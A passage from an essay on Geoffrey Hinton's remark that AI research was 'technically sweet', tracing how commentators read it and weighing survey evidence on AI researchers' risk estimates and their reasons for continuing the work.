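Hinton has not reversed his judgement on his own past. If anything, he has become more lenient, because what he called the "normal excuse" in 2023 he was stating as plain fact by 2025. He also still seems to feel the appeal of discovery. When Zhao asked what a young researcher should do today, Hinton recommended AI safety. He then added that, for intellectual curiosity, it would be "exciting" to look for another idea as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, though with so many clever people looking, you probably wouldn't be the one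 to find it.

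## How others read the remark, and whether it fits AI researchers

Few people have quoted Hinton's remark to Bostrom, but many more have repeated the Oppenheimer line that Metz reported in 2023. The two are easy to confuse because both use the word "sweet".

### Who has used it

Bill Benzon's blog post of 17 November 2015, *Horikoshi among us today*, is probably the earliest commentary. Benzon quoted the exchange and asked whether the aircraft designer Jiro Horikoshi had also thought "that building planes was technically sweet". Horikoshi designed the Zero, the Japanese navy's fighter in the Second World War. In one way he is a better match for Hinton than Oppenheimer is, because people can enjoy designing aircraft without any interest in war, and Hinton worried about what governments would do with his work. But the navy ordered the Zero as a weapon, so Horikoshi knew from the start what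 it was for. Benzon added that he thought Bostrom was wrong about superintelligence, but he still found Hinton's answer worth noting.

The remark seems to have drawn little further attention until Hinton left Google in May 2023. In *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, a thread on a forum whose members often discuss AI risk, one commenter linked to the 2015 profile and wrote, "Hinton seems to be more responsible now!"

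That same month, Paul Taylor recalled in *T for Transformer*, a post on the London Review of Books blog, Hinton saying that "whatever it led to, he would have done it anyway". Taylor's paraphrase is stronger than the 2015 remark, in which Hinton explained why he was doing the research but did not say that no consequence could have stopped him. Taylor also found it extraordinary how recently Hinton seemed to have changed his mind about the dangers. That is fair regarding the arrival of superintelligence, but he overlooks the fear of governments that led to the remark.

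Most other writers who connect Hinton with the word "sweet" are repeating Metz. One blogger, who had been writing for years about what he called the "Oppenheimer Principle", quoted Metz's paragraph within days and found the moment "piquant". Alpañés opened his El País article with the same line in October 2026. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) contains the line only because it reproduces Metz's article. These repetitions show that the line is popular but add no new testimony about what Hinton said.

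Other writers make the comparison without using either quotation. Confino (2024), in *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*, likened Hinton to Oppenheimer, Einstein and Alfred Nobel, and described him as "both Prometheus and Cassandra".

Hinton's 2015 remark does not seem to have appeared in books or academic papers, though it is hard to be sure. It is at most a minor symbol, familiar to readers of one well-known profile and to some people who follow the debate about AI risk. The famous version is Oppenheimer's general rule about scientists, whereas Hinton was talking about himself.

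### Excuse, admission or riposte

The forum commenter's phrase "more responsible now" implies that Hinton was irresponsible before, and Taylor agrees that the remark "sounds irresponsible". On this reading, Hinton was making an excuse.

Philosophers usually distinguish justifying an act, which means claiming it was right, from excusing it, which means conceding it was wrong but denying full blame. "Too sweet" plainly fails as a justification, but it could be an excuse, since "too" suggests a temptation that was hard to resist. It would be a weak excuse, because giving in to temptation once is easier to forgive than doing so throughout a career. Hinton also passed over better excuses when he set aside "the usual arguments".

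If Hinton was irresponsible, it was for carrying on with the research, not for being frank about his reasons. Critics who blame him for carrying on are asking scientists to restrain themselves, and perhaps to think less of colleagues who won't.

The wording reads much more like a candid admission of why Hinton was doing the research than a defense of doing it. When Bostrom asked him why, Hinton began his reply with "the truth is".

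Hinton's explanation may still be incomplete. People often misjudge their own motives, and curiosity is one of the more flattering ones to admit. Google had bought Hinton's company two years earlier for $44 million, according to Confino. A scientist who said he stayed for the money, or to prove his old critics wrong, would have made a worse impression on Bostrom and the other researchers standing nearby.

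If Hinton was being candid, warning scientists about the consequences of their work will not be enough to restrain them. Hinton needed no warning, since he had just described the consequences himself. Others would have to change what researchers are allowed to do or what they gain by doing it. Employers and funders could do some of this, and governments could do more.

Taylor took the remark as "a mild riposte to the questioner", hinting that society should not depend on individuals "with human frailties" to protect it. Bostrom's question seems to assume that a scientist who foresees harm ought to stop. Hinton could have been replying that it is unwise to rely heavily on scientists to stop.

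But Hinton did not mention society's duty to protect itself, and he probably did not mean it. He had just called himself "hopeless" because he expected political systems to abuse AI, so he would hardly have recommended them as the safeguard. Perhaps he trusted neither scientists nor governments, which would explain the hopelessness but is much more pessimistic than Taylor's view.

Taylor's conclusion may be right even if Hinton never meant it. A society that relies on scientists' self-restraint is poorly protected when a well-informed scientist carries on because the work is so attractive. It would need more protection from laws, including laws that bind governments, such as limits on surveillance. How much this matters depends on how many researchers are like Hinton, since one scientist who can't resist a discovery poses little threat if most others can.

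### What researchers expect

The remark fits a researcher only if they expect serious harm from their work and continue mainly because it fascinates them. Surveys provide a fair amount of evidence about what AI researchers expect, but very little about why they keep working.

The usual source for AI researchers' views on extreme risk is a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023. They received answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those invited. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the main question, about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among the 1,321 people who received this version was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures.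 Other respondents answered a version that specified human inability to control AI, and their median was 10%.

These figures are three years old. In July 2025 Grace replied to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that results from a 2024 round would follow soon. But in November 2026 Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as the benchmark. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%, but their answers can't replace a new survey of the researchers.

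Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. This criticism has some merit. People who had never thought about extinction may feel obliged to give a number when asked, and may avoid zero because it looks overconfident.

A team at University College London (UCL) avoided the problem by asking more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). The researchers worked in universities, companies and government, and the team sorted their replies largely by hand. It concluded that the existential threat was not the main worry for most of them. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) give the academic account of the same work in *What are AI researchers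 worried about?*

The UCL result is compatible with a median of 5%. Someone can put the chance of human extinction at 5% and still answer "misinformation" when asked what worries them most, especially if misinformation is already here. In 2015, Hinton similarly told the Guardian that surveillance scared him more than Musk's predictions did.

Still, neither survey suggests that the typical researcher is "hopeless". People who seek out debates about extinction are much gloomier. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave an average probability of 50.5% beforehand, though the organisers had changed the question slightly.

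Hinton's answer to Bostrom was about governments using AI against people, so extinction is also the wrong harm to ask about when judging whether researchers resemble him as he was then. In 2023, more than half of Grace's respondents thought that authoritarian control through AI deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. But being concerned about an outcome is weaker than expecting it, and Hinton said that political systems *will* use AI this way.

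Many researchers also dislike the speed of development. In a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), about four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% favoured it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of respondents to a newer survey wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. Some of them presumably help to build such systems, but a university researcher can favour a slowdown without giving up anything.

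### Why they carry on

We can't infer motives from any of these answers. Three researchers could all tell Grace that they put the chance of extinction at 5%, yet have different reasons for staying in the field. One might stay because it pays well, another because she thinks her work will bring the figure down to 4%, and a third because he finds the problems irresistible.

Nobody seems to have put Bostrom's question to a large sample of AI researchers. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, but about what would happen if AI took over AI research, not why people stay in the field. If somebody did ask a large sample, many would probably give the usual arguments, and Hinton's remark is a reason to wonder whether those would be their real reasons.

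A 2019 survey came a little closer, because it asked what researchers would do about a particular misuse. Of 524 machine-learning researchers, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Although saying this is much easier than doing it, most respondents did not say they would resign.

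AI researchers may be motivated by the expected benefits of their work rather than by curiosity. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, opens with the hope that AI could create "a dramatically better future". It also warns that AI could soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories include senior staff such as Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI.

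The signatories also write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed.

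Researchers who carry on only because their rivals will not stop should welcome a slowdown that applies to everyone, while those who cannot bear to wait for the next discovery should dislike it, because it would delay the discovery for them too. So the statement is some evidence that competition matters more than curiosity to those who signed. The evidence is fairly weak, because they asked for the means to slow down rather than an actual slowdown, and signing takes little effort.

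Signing publicly may be harder for some employees than for others. According to akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatory list from 28 July, 267 of the 1,134 people who had signed by then did so anonymously. They may have been worried about their careers or just wanted to avoid publicity.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, does not think competition excuses AI companies. He says in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a September 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, that they exaggerate how far this is "a pure coordination problem" and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". Earlier that month, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had quickly agreed. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models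 that month. Competition would explain the releases, but a simpler possible explanation is that neither company wanted to slow down very much.

Researchers in the same story said that AI laboratories celebrate the people who build new models more than those who urge caution. Admiration from colleagues is a different motive from curiosity, though a researcher would find it hard to tell them apart when the most admired work is also the most interesting. Pay is even harder to detect as a motive in public statements, because researchers rarely say publicly that they stay for the salary.

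Some researchers stay because they hope to make AI safer. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told the makers of the videos covered by Reuters that the chance of human extinction from AI was at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high". Evan Hubinger of Anthropic also puts it above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Both are known for safety research, which gives them an answer to Bostrom's question that Hinton did not have in 2015.

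Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making AI follow human intentions, joined the company's board and its safety committee in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he shares the fear of AI rapidly improving itself. If he joined to reduce that danger, his case is nearly the reverse of Hinton's, because the danger draws him to the work. Critics could reply that a company gains credibility when people with such fears join it, and that safety researchers find their problems fascinating too.

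The closest recent parallel to Hinton is Jacob Coxon, who spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic helping to make models more capable. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, aged 27, and wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. In his posts, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he also says that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press.

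If Coxon is right about his former colleagues, people inside the leading companies are much more frightened than the published researchers whom Grace surveyed. He may have generalised from the colleagues who confided in him. His account would also make it more important to explain why researchers continue, because it describes many people who expect something worse than Hinton did in 2015 and still do the work. Coxon did not say that they stay for the pleasure of discovery, and his own resignation shows that a researcher who helps to build these systems can stop.
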